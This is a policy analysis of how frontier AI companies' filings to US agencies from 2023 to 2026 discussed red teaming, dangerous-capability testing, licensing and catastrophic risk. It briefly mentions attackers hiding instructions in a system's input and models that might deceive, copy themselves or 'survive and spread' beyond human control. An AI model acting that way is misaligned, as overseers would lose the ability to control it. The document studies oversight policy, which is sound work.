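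Microsoft told NIST that a typical red-teaming exercise led by third-party experts cost between $25,000 and $75,000 in early 2024. That is a serious expense for a small company, which supports Microsoft's view that red teaming shouldn't be a universal requirement. But it is trivial for a frontier developer, since even $75,000 is less than 1% of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train.

#### Secret knowledge and legal risk

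Microsoft's best suggestions were about testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. This testing requires people who understand such weapons, often with security clearances, and people who are good at probing AI models. Very few people are both, and Microsoft called them "unicorns". It wanted the government to bring the two groups together through a lead agency, so that companies wouldn't have to approach every specialized agency separately. Microsoft recognized that NIST couldn't assign the job to another agency, but thought NIST could draw attention to the need.

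Microsoft also warned that some tests might break the law. A well-meaning tester could face legal problems for asking a model to produce malware or instructions for a biological weapon. Microsoft suggested considering safe harbors, which are legal protections for people who stay within agreed limits. Without these protections, companies might avoid the most important tests or leave them to the people least worried about breaking the law.

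Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of its answer to a UK government request in 2023, reports that the company had already hired a third party to test its model for misuse relevant to national security. It also repeats Anthropic's call for more NIST funding.

The government did take on part of the work. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, more than two years after the four companies wrote to NIST, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as summarized in daily.dev's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release*.

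#### Access to the model

OpenAI told NIST that it gave expert red teamers early versions of its models, with different amounts of fine-tuning and different safeguards. This is much better than testing only the finished product, because if a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned not to share it. If it has the knowledge, someone who later finds a way around the refusal could get it.

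OpenAI did not say that testers could fine-tune a model themselves. Anthropic had told NTIA in 2023 that testers need to do this. Testers who can use only the versions a company provides must rely on the company to have thought of the right ones.

Microsoft offered less, writing that its red teams typically approach a system as an ordinary user or attacker would, sometimes with permission to send requests faster than the usual limits allow. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a chatbot's safeguards, but a poor way to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, because the thief could remove the safeguards.

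### What standard to test against

Anthropic asked NIST to put its "limited resources" into "building a robust and standardized benchmark for generative AI systems", according to Axios. The benchmark was meant to give companies a standard to meet beyond their own internal tests. A common benchmark would let officials compare models from different companies and make it harder for a company to pick whichever test its model passes.

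Microsoft thought a single set of metrics would be very difficult to create. Its example was two AI systems, one that summarizes sales tables and one that summarizes emails. An attacker might hide malicious instructions in the input to either system, but no single test input would work for both. Testers who used the wrong questions would mostly get error messages.

Both companies had a point, because Microsoft's example is about finished products, while the most serious dangers come from the underlying models. Microsoft acknowledged that interfaces vary less between models than between products. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious could work on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with few changes. So a standard benchmark is much more practical for dangerous capabilities than for the everyday quality of AI products.

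Microsoft explained the harder problem of determining whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Test questions may leak into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability. Small changes in wording can also change the result. Microsoft wrote that researchers had no widely accepted way to prove a test valid, and that evaluations of new abilities in models were "currently anecdotal". For CBRN risks, developers had made so little progress on measurement that they relied more on red teaming, despite its limits.

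Microsoft therefore wanted NIST to start by defining what makes a test valid and reliable. NIST would then keep a catalog of the capabilities and risks that matter most to the government, along with the tests that met its criteria. This would take longer than building one benchmark, but NIST would be less likely to make a bad test an official standard. A sensible plan would have combined the two proposals, with NIST starting on a few of the most dangerous capabilities and checking each test before anyone relied on it.

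Google, like several other large companies including IBM and Salesforce, wanted US guidance to work with rules elsewhere, and Microsoft wanted NIST to coordinate with other countries' AI safety institutes. With compatible standards, developers wouldn't have to repeat the same test in every country, and a small country could use results that it couldn't afford to produce itself. But if the tests are bad, international agreement would lead more countries to use them. Google was answering NIST's question about international standards, but a developer couldn't use the "general roadmap" that Axios describes to find out whether its model could help make a weapon.

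By 2025, developers were publishing a lot about such tests without a binding standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for what such reports should disclose. The three reports were among the most detailed available on chemical and biological testing. Public reports let outsiders check a company's methods, but the company still decides how to act on the results.

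### What would follow from a bad result

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft told NIST what test result would have stopped it from releasing a model. OpenAI wrote that red teaming "may help inform leadership decision-making" on whether and how to release a model. Microsoft wrote that companies should use evaluations to understand a system and improve it, "not just for 'scoring'". Both statements leave the decision to the company and do not commit it to any particular action.

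Microsoft was wary of fixed limits. It gave the example of medical transcription, where software that makes fewer mistakes than people do would be an improvement even if it wasn't perfect. This argument works for transcription but not for a model that can help start a pandemic, because there is no level of human-caused pandemics that society already accepts.

Microsoft had described a more formal process a few months earlier, in its paper for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release. The board had reviewed GPT-4, among other models. Reaching a threshold led only to a review, and Microsoft didn't say what findings would lead the board to refuse a release.

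Anthropic had made the clearest public commitment, though in a separate document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which first took effect in September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause training larger models or delay releasing them whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level. It also recognized that promising to red-team a model might not be enough, and that higher levels might require showing that red teamers had failed to elicit catastrophic risks. That is much more demanding, although it still depends on the red teamers' skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has since added rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

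Google DeepMind published a comparable policy in May 2024 and Microsoft did so in February 2025, both after the NIST deadline. When NIST asked its questions, only the other two companies had a public rule for what to do about a dangerous model, and neither rule was legally binding.

A license would have given the government some control over that decision, but OpenAI didn't mention licensing in its filing, and Microsoft didn't call for it in any of its 19 recommendations to NIST on evaluation and red teaming. NIST hadn't asked about licensing, so these omissions aren't evidence that either company had changed its mind.

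Microsoft's statements about outside testers are better evidence of a difference. Its licensing plan of May 2023 would have required external experts to test frontier models before release. In February 2024, Microsoft told NIST that external review "may or may not require red teaming". This wording applied to AI systems of every kind, so it doesn't directly contradict the plan. Microsoft had also told the UK government that it was preparing for outside experts to test any new frontier models it trained. But an official who read only the NIST letter wouldn't have learned that Microsoft had wanted to make such testing compulsory.

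## How directly the filings named catastrophic risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft seldom used the word "catastrophe" or similar terms when they wrote to the government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's comments to NTIA and OpenAI's and Microsoft's replies to NIST total about 190,000 characters and contain only two such terms. OpenAI mentioned "catastrophically dangerous risks" to NIST, and Anthropic mentioned "existential risks" to NTIA while describing another organization's work.

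All three companies wrote about severe harm in milder language, and OpenAI's strictest proposal, a license requirement, appears in a filing that never mentions catastrophe. The number of alarming words in a filing is therefore a poor guide to how worried the company was, and an even worse guide to what it wanted the government to do.

### Counting the words

Explicit terms are "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction" and their variants, which name extreme harm outright. Indirect terms, such as "dangerous capabilities" or "risks to public safety", point to severe harm without naming catastrophe. The counts below include a company's own headings but leave out footnotes, links, names of organizations, and questions copied from the agency.

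These rules affect the results. A search of OpenAI's NIST filing for the whole word "catastrophic" returns nothing, because OpenAI wrote "catastrophically". Microsoft used NIST's topics as headings in its letter, so one of the letter's references to CBRN risks is NIST's wording.

The table covers the four companies' nine known filings and gives word counts for four of those filings. The other five are marked "not counted" because the table relies on news summaries for them, and a summary can show what a company asked for but not which words it avoided.

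| Filing | Length | Explicit terms | Main indirect terms | Harms named | Strongest measure requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, NTIA | 6 pages (15,000 characters) | 0 | "dangerous capabilities" (5), "public safety" (1) | Misuse; loss of control by implication | License to create the most capable models |
| Anthropic, NTIA | 21 pages (55,000 characters) | 1 | "dangerous capabilities" (4), "critical risks" (3) | Misuse, loss of control, weapons, cyberattack | Halting the release of models above a risk threshold |
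| Google, NTIA | 33 pages | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Independent risk assessments for high-risk AI |
| Microsoft, NTIA | 16 pages | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Licenses for models and data centers |
| Google, OSTP | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Full use of NIST's voluntary framework |
| OpenAI, NIST | 22,000 characters | 1 | "biorisk" (8), "CBRN" (2) | Misuse, loss of control, weapons, cyberattack | Nothing binding |
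| Anthropic, NIST | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | A standardized benchmark |
| Google, NIST | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | A general roadmap |
| Microsoft, NIST | 25 pages (97,000 characters) | 0 | "CBRN" (5) | Misuse, weapons; cyberattacks mainly against AI systems | Nothing binding; joint testing by government and industry |

Counts of zero and one are too small to rank the filings by openness. Without one adverb, OpenAI's reply to NIST would have had a count of zero, the same as Microsoft's. Adjusting for length doesn't help. OpenAI used one explicit term in 22,000 characters and Anthropic used one in 55,000, so OpenAI's filing would count as two and a half times as frank, even though Anthropic described a wider range of things a dangerous model might do.

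Anthropic described the possible harms more specifically than OpenAI did. In June 2023, OpenAI mentioned a "malicious actor" and a badly aligned model, but no weapon, disease or cyberattack. Anthropic named specific abilities to test for, such as designing weapons and launching cyberattacks. An official could have started looking for people to run Anthropic's tests, but would have had to guess what OpenAI thought might threaten public safety.

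None of the four filings gave even a rough figure for the harm in deaths or money, as California's definition of catastrophic risk later did.

Microsoft's letter shows how much an agency's questions can shape the answers. It mentioned CBRN risks five times and child sexual abuse material about 30 times, mostly because NIST had asked about AI-generated content. People were already using AI to make such material, so the emphasis is reasonable. But none of Microsoft's 27 recommendations is specifically about weapons, and the letter doesn't discuss loss of control. When Microsoft wrote about human oversight, it mostly meant users checking an AI's answers before relying on them. In its July commitments, however, Microsoft (2023) had promised safety practices to keep its high-risk models "within human control".

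### How a word count misreads OpenAI

In June 2023, OpenAI used no explicit terms for catastrophic risk, and its strongest request was for licensing. In February 2024, it used one such term but requested nothing binding. Judging by its wording alone, OpenAI became more worried over that period, but judging by its requests, it became less worried.

In its NTIA filing, OpenAI opened the section on licensing by supporting licenses for future models because they might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities to pose significant risks to public safety". In its NIST filing, it introduced its Preparedness Framework for "catastrophically dangerous risks" and listed the four areas it tracked. Each passage is two sentences and 46 words long.

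The narrow list contains only the explicit terms. The broad list adds "dangerous capabilities", "public safety", "national security", weapons (including CBRN), autonomy, and models that aren't aligned with human values.

| | NTIA passage, June 2023 | NIST passage, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list | 0 | 1 ("catastrophically") |
| Broad list | 2 ("dangerous capabilities", "public safety") | 3 ("catastrophically", CBRN, "autonomy") |
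| Binding measure requested | Registration and licensing | None |

The NTIA passage contains no terms from the narrow list, which wrongly suggests that it has nothing to do with severe harm. A company doesn't normally ask the government to license its products over minor harms. The broad list corrects this, and the difference between two terms and three means very little. The whole NTIA comment contains seven phrases from the broad list and none from the narrow one. Neither list covers the request for a license, so anyone comparing the filings has to record such requests separately.

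The new word in 2024 probably came from the framework, which defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI left this definition out of its NIST filing, so an official who didn't follow the link would have seen the word without learning how much harm it meant. OpenAI also opened the filing with artificial general intelligence, a term it hadn't used with NTIA. It described this as AI at least as smart as a person, and introduced it only as something that should benefit humanity.

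A broad list of search terms also produces false matches. Searching for "align" finds OpenAI's remark to NTIA about a model that is "not properly aligned with human values", which is the comment's clearest reference to loss of control. It also finds at least eight hits in Microsoft's letter, all about matching up things like metrics, standards and terminology. Two of the three mentions of national security in Anthropic's NTIA comment are about the theft or disclosure of sensitive company information.

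Someone therefore has to decide what each hit means, and two careful readers may disagree. Anthropic's "critical risks from advanced AI", for example, should probably count as a reference to severe harm, because Anthropic's examples were deception and autonomy, but the phrase could also cover much smaller failures.

### Anthropic's mention of existential risk

Anthropic used an explicit term for catastrophic risk only once, on page 9, in a list of ways to evaluate models. It gave two examples of outside auditing: a Stanford project that compares language models on a common set of measures, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was leading "an effort to detect existential risks" from AI. Anthropic then discussed the drawbacks of both and noted that ARC was still building its standards and tools.

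Anthropic didn't explain what an existential risk was or how likely one might be, or say that it agreed with ARC that AI might pose one. Readers could infer that it agreed from the "survive and spread" tests the two organizations were working on together, but Anthropic didn't describe those tests until page 17, and didn't mention existential risk there.

The two passages are much easier to understand together, because a model that can survive and spread might escape human control for good. Page 9 contains an alarming phrase with no explanation, and page 17 describes a strange-sounding test without explaining why failing it would be so serious.

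Anthropic's comment contains no form of "catastrophe" or "extinction", but it links to documents that are more direct. One is *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay in which the company wrote that the results of deploying untrustworthy AI "could be catastrophic". Two other links, in the comment's discussion of testing for dangerous capabilities, lead to a Google DeepMind post about *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

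Anthropic left its strongest language out of the text that officials were most likely to read, though anyone who followed the links could find its views.

### What the leaders were saying in public

On May 22, 2023, three weeks before the NTIA deadline, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," they wrote. They also wanted an international inspection authority that would focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

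OpenAI's comment to NTIA proposes much the same plan as the post, with special rules for the most capable systems and lighter treatment for the rest. But the comment refers to "significant risks to public safety" and "future generations" of foundation models, while the post referred to existential risk and superintelligence. The post was about systems further in the future, which explains only part of the difference, because OpenAI was also asking NTIA for a licensing requirement on models that didn't exist yet, and the case for it depended on how dangerous those models might become.

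Altman had also been guarded in front of the Senate on May 16. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman said only then that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" and that the technology could "go quite wrong". This language was still closer to the NTIA comment than to the post he published six days later.

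#### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on May 30. It is a single sentence of 22 words, which declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Senior people from all four companies signed it:

- **OpenAI:** Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.
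- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- **Google:** Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president.
- **Microsoft:** Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer.

Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of Google and Microsoft, didn't sign.

The statement is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's NTIA comment, because it names the worst possible outcome but makes no specific request. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. That made it easy for people with different views to sign, so a signature is limited evidence of what the signer believed. A signer could put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still think it deserved as much attention as nuclear war.

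The signatures do show that these executives were willing to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", which appears in none of the four counted filings. OpenAI used the word again on July 5, when it announced a research team for controlling superintelligent AI and warned that such a system could lead to "human extinction". OpenAI was therefore writing openly about the worst outcomes both about three weeks before its NTIA comment and about three weeks after it. It did not go from calm to alarmed between June 2023 and the following February, although the word count could give that impression.

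#### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's official language was milder to begin with. MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* quotes the warning in Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper that not all actors are "well-intentioned or well-equipped" to deal with the "challenges" of highly capable models. Microsoft chose the mild word "challenges" even though it was arguing for a licensing agency. The policy paper's wording is therefore close to that of the company's letter to NIST, even though two of its top technical executives had signed the extinction statement.

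Google's comment to NTIA seems to have put less emphasis on extreme cases. According to Search Engine Journal, the company suggested focusing on the most likely ways AI could significantly affect society. Taken literally, this would give catastrophic risk a much lower priority, even though an unlikely disaster can still be the greatest danger. A 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people means 10,000 deaths on average, which is far worse than a fault that is certain to kill 100.

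Google may only have meant that auditors shouldn't spend time on trivial or far-fetched problems, and "significantly" allows some consideration of how bad an outcome would be. But Hassabis had just signed a statement that listed AI alongside nuclear war, which governments plan for because of how bad it would be, not because it is likely.

### A filing that discussed extinction openly

*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), a reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), mentioned extinction but was still a sober policy document. All four authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, but the views were their own.

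One filing described the danger in a single paragraph. As developers train models with more data and computing power, the models become more capable and can gain abilities that nobody intended or predicted. Some of these might be dangerous, such as manipulating people, finding weaknesses in software or developing new biological weapons. Malicious people might use these abilities, or the system might use them inadvertently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". The filing added that "some even think" certain combinations of abilities could lead to human extinction.

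The filings directly described catastrophe as a possibility, but attributed the idea of extinction to other researchers, citing two papers. Richard Ngo, first author of one of the papers, worked at OpenAI.

This argument is more useful to a skeptical official than anything in OpenAI's NTIA comment, because the official can challenge each step. They might accept that larger models are more capable but doubt that new abilities appear unpredictably, or accept both and point out that making a weapon also takes a laboratory. A skeptic has much less to examine in OpenAI's phrase "significant risks to public safety."

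Schuett and colleagues also help clarify what OpenAI probably meant. They defined frontier models as those with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to cause severe harm to public safety and global security", a definition taken from a forthcoming paper whose authors included Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI's wording to NTIA was so similar that the company almost certainly used "public safety" as specialists did, to include harm on a very large scale. But an official at a telecommunications agency could easily have taken the phrase to refer to faulty products or ordinary crime.

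Counting words in their reply raises the same problems as before. Their section on risks contains two explicit terms in the main text and a third in a footnote, in the title of a paper about whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. A careless count would also include a fourth from one author's biography, although her affiliation with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge is not evidence of what the filing argued.

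On the narrow list, that one section scores two and OpenAI's entire NTIA comment scores zero, but OpenAI took the firmer position on licensing. Schuett and colleagues thought frontier models might need a license in the future, but they were unsure whether the next generation would justify one, and they worried about stifling innovation. They suggested it might be enough to require risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, shared guidelines for release, monitoring afterwards and cybersecurity standards. They also wanted developers to report large training runs, and computing providers to check who their biggest customers were. They didn't think self-regulation and civil liability would be sufficient without such rules.

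## Explanations for what the companies asked, tested against their 2025 filings

People usually explain the companies' 2023 requests in one of three ways: the companies were worried about their technology, they wanted rules that would burden their rivals, or they were telling an administration that wanted safeguards what it hoped to hear. More than one explanation may be true of the same company, or even the same executive.

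The best available test came in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for public comment on AI policy. By then the models were more capable and the government was much less interested in regulating them. OpenAI dropped its request for licensing, and Anthropic attached a condition to its request for mandatory testing. These changes suggest the companies were adapting to their audience, but adapting to the same audience doesn't explain why they kept disagreeing with one another.

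### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is that the companies were worried about catastrophic risk. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to developers that don't, so a worried developer would want a law that binds everyone, even if the law is expensive. Altman had also warned about superhuman AI years before OpenAI had a product to protect. If the companies were worried, we would expect them to ask for stricter rules as their models become more dangerous, whoever is president, and to keep safety promises that cost them money.

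Another possible explanation is that the companies wanted to hold back competitors. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for free markets, made this argument in the week of Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. Its *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* calls licensing "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and warns that compliance costs would hinder competition. This motive is compatible with sincere concern, since an executive who fears AI may still prefer the safety rule that his own company can most easily afford. If large companies had this motive, we would expect them to favor licensing, resist rules that affect the products they already sell, and press harder for barriers when a cheap competitor appears.

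If the companies were mainly responding to their audience, their requests should change when the government does, and in roughly the same direction. In 2023, Biden's officials wanted safeguards, and senators from both parties had discussed licenses. Agreeing with them earned goodwill and carried little risk, since Congress wasn't close to passing a law.

### The evidence from 2023

Google was much larger than OpenAI and could have afforded a license as easily as Microsoft, yet it argued against a single AI regulator. This counts against the idea that big companies want licensing because it keeps small ones out. Google may still have acted out of self-interest, since it was trying to catch up with OpenAI in chatbots and a system that slowed everyone down would have preserved OpenAI's lead. But if self-interest could have led Google to either support or oppose a single regulator, its opposition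 isn't evidence of that motive.

Google's answer is also some evidence against the audience explanation, because all four companies wrote to the same agency about the same questions under the same president, and they disagreed. OpenAI and Microsoft raised licensing even though NTIA hadn't asked about it, but they may have had Congress in mind.

In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In a paper it sent those officials in 2022, OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The high-risk rules could have affected a product OpenAI was already selling, while the license it later proposed to NTIA would have applied only to future models.

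A company protecting its revenue would want this combination, but so would a company that thought GPT-3 was fairly harmless and its successors might not be. The TIME report is good evidence that OpenAI didn't welcome every kind of regulation, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's fear of future models was sincere.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

A company worried about catastrophic risk should keep its safety promises even when nobody can enforce them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 companies that eventually signed, giving a point for each question where a company's own public documents, up to December 31, 2024,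 showed that it had done what it promised.

OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were all in the top six, with at least 60% each. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not.

The companies that had warned most about severe risk also did better than most at documenting their safety work. The scores measure what companies published, so a company with excellent security that tells nobody about it gets a zero. Supporting AI education also earns a point, just as outside red teaming does. The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside red teamers for GPT-4 before it promised to use them.

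Timing also limits the study, because its evidence ends 20 days before President Trump took office and so covers only the period when the government that had asked for the promises was in power. Both worried companies and companies trying to please Biden's officials would be expected to score high.

Promises to stop work are a harder test, because a company that keeps one could lose its place in the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had committed to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, judged that the three companies had weakened or dropped those promises.

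This counts against the explanation that the companies were worried, though not decisively. A worried company may think that pausing alone would achieve nothing if it expects its competitors to continue. But it should then push harder for a law that can make every company stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree about whether there should be such a law.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

OSTP published its new request on February 6, 2025, to help it write an AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal program that helped run the consultation, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. OSTP had asked specifically about licensing in 2023, but this time it asked for "priority actions" to include in the plan (Federal Register, 2025).

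| Company | Main request in 2023 | What became of it in March 2025 | Severe risk in the 2025 filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A license to create the most capable models | Dropped in favor of voluntary testing | Cyber and CBRN risks, mentioned in passing |
| Anthropic | Registration of large training runs, and outside red teaming before release | Registration dropped; compulsory testing only if there is evidence of critical risk | Biological weapons, with test results; cybersecurity |
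| Google | Sector regulators, with independent assessments of high-risk AI | Sector regulation kept; voluntary evaluations of frontier models | Cyber and CBRN risks, briefly |
| Microsoft | Licenses for models and data centers | No mention of licenses in news summaries | Cybersecurity, according to the summaries |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used no explicit terms for catastrophic risk in their 2025 filings. As in 2023, counting such terms does not show the large differences in what the companies discussed.

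#### OpenAI

In OpenAI's filing, its vice president of global affairs proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Companies that let federal agencies test their models on secure premises would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability. That protection would include exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

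In 2023, OpenAI said it would support new duties for companies like itself. In 2025, it offered cooperation in exchange for relief from duties that states might impose.

The filing is 15 pages long and mentions CBRN risks once, in parentheses. In the five-page introduction, Lehane warned that the Chinese government could make the developer DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm, but he didn't describe any comparable danger from American models. The newsletter article *What AI companies want from Trump* (Transformer, 2025) is therefore slightly unfair when it says the introduction never mentions AI risks.

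Two people at OpenAI gave different reasons for the change. Transformer reports that an employee who posts as Roon, giving a personal view, said the company was "crafting their communication to the audience" and had to work out what the White House would be "receptive to", which matches the audience explanation. Lehane told a reporter that the biggest risk of AI might be "missing out on the opportunity", which sounds more like a change of mind about the danger.

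GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* reports that Altman went further in May 2025, telling the Senate that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier, he had listed a licensing agency as his "number one" recommendation. In 2025 he still wanted "sensible regulation", according to Fortune (2025), as long as it "does not slow us down". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI policy, who guessed that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

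#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) no longer asked for a registry, or for outside red teaming before every release of an advanced system. It wrote that developers should have to test their systems "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. In 2023, Anthropic had also wanted the government to build testing capacity first, but it wanted testing to become mandatory once there were enough good testers, regardless of what they had found.

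The condition is odd because Anthropic later supplied some of the evidence itself. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a DeepSeek model that anyone could download, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm. Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

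Anthropic asked the new administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created, so it wasn't simply telling the new officials what they wanted to hear. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) notes that mass firings had hit both the institute and NIST.

But Anthropic left out deception and self-copying models, two of its main concerns in 2023. It came closest when it asked for a study of security requirements that would ensure "sufficient control over" highly autonomous models.

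Anthropic's proposals on chips had also shifted toward exports. In 2023, it suggested a registry of who buys the most advanced chips. In 2025, it wanted tighter export controls, including a lower limit on orders that could go to some countries without review. The existing limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million. Tighter controls would hold back both Chinese weapons programs and Chinese competitors, so the request is as consistent with self-interest as with concern about risk.

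#### Google

Google had less to retract from its 2023 position than other companies did. In its 2025 response to OSTP, it repeated that regulation should focus on particular uses of AI and build on existing rules for each sector. It also wrote that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long, and asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

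The filing makes clear Google's position on liability, which news reports of its 2023 comment had left open. Google said that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers shouldn't be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. That would protect a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon, even if the developer had skipped the tests that could have revealed the danger.

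In 2025, however, Google proposed more on testing than those reports say it did in 2023. It wanted the government to be able to evaluate the most capable models for CBRN and cyber dangers, regardless of which industry would use them. A developer's home government would do the testing, and other countries would accept the result. The plan would save Google from repeating tests in dozens of countries, but it would also partly address the problem of models that belong to no sector. Its weakness is that Google wanted the evaluations to be voluntary.

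#### Microsoft

Microsoft asked for investment in infrastructure, training and access to data, and supported NIST, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* (2025) says Microsoft also supported the use of AI in defense and laws against deepfake fraud. Neither summary mentions licensing or biological weapons, though both summaries are short.

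Brad Smith's Senate testimony in May 2025 supports the impression that Microsoft's priorities had changed. In his written statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he named three priorities: faster innovation, wider use of AI, and exports to allies. In 2023, he had told senators that federal law should require safety brakes. He still wanted government standards, though. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, Smith said yes. Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

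Microsoft continued to support part of its 2023 plan, but as trade policy. Meyer reports that Microsoft wanted more funding to enforce a rule that advanced chips could go only to foreign data centers that the US government had certified as secure. It worried that Chinese companies could rent powerful chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that didn't ask who their customers were. This position closely resembles the licensed data centers and "know your customer" duties Microsoft proposed in 2023, but the aim was now to keep computing power from China. The policy would also have burdened small companies that compete with Microsoft's cloud business.

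### Why the comparison can't settle the question alone

Between 2023 and 2025 the models became more dangerous, but the companies asked for milder rules. If they had been acting only out of worry, they should have asked for stricter ones. The explanation that they tailored their requests to the administration in office fits better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Trump's officials for less than they had asked of Biden's, and Microsoft apparently did too.

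The 2025 filings don't rule out the possibility that companies had talked about risk to get a regulatory moat, though Transformer hoped they would put an end to what it called an "always absurd idea". In 2023, OpenAI's closest competitors were American, and a US license would have applied to them. By March 2025, OpenAI was also worried about DeepSeek, which a US license couldn't have covered. A purely selfish company might also have dropped the idea of licensing by then, because a license would have slowed it down but not its Chinese rival. OpenAI did suggest other measures against Chinese companies, including bans on their equipment and on some of their models in friendly countries.

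The government's question had changed along with the president. OSTP asked how to keep America dominant, so a company that wrote mostly about electricity and exports was answering the question. The companies also had far more money at stake. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single fiscal year, and Altman described Stargate, a $500 billion data center project.

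A regulator's delay becomes expensive at that scale. If a licensing dispute left $100 billion of equipment idle for six months, the interest alone, at 5% a year, would be $2.5 billion. A company could be as worried about catastrophic risk as ever and still decide that it could no longer afford to wait for a license.

Altman told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after his 2023 testimony. He thought Congress had failed to do so because the technology moves quickly and people find it hard to "regulate the right things and not slow down innovation". His account may explain why there is no federal law, but it doesn't explain why he came to oppose the kind of approval he had once recommended.

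### What the companies have asked for in 2026

The companies' 2026 positions are a useful second test, because the president hasn't changed since the 2025 filings.

In June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The proposal is stricter than the voluntary partnership of 2025 and much weaker than the license of 2023.

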